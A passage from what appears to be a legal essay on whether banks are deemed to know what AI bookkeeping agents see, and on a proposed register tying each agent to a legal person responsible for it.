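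The bank has a good argument that it didn't know about the email, because the agent worked for the shop. That argument is weaker if the bank supplied the agent. *Bank of New England* let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew, but software is not an employee, and the Court of Appeal in Shah's case left open whether a suspicion produced by a computer counts as the bank's. An objective test avoids that question, but it is then unclear whether everything a customer shows the bank's agent becomes the bank's information. If so, a bank that offers customers a bookkeeping agent may have to search their correspondence for crime. Otherwise, the bank could profit from the agent while ignoring what it finds.

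*Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised a narrower question on 16 November 2026: how can a bank tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money? Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legal person, and are promoting their own design for one. The bank could use a register to find out whom to ask about the false invoice, but not what the agent had read.
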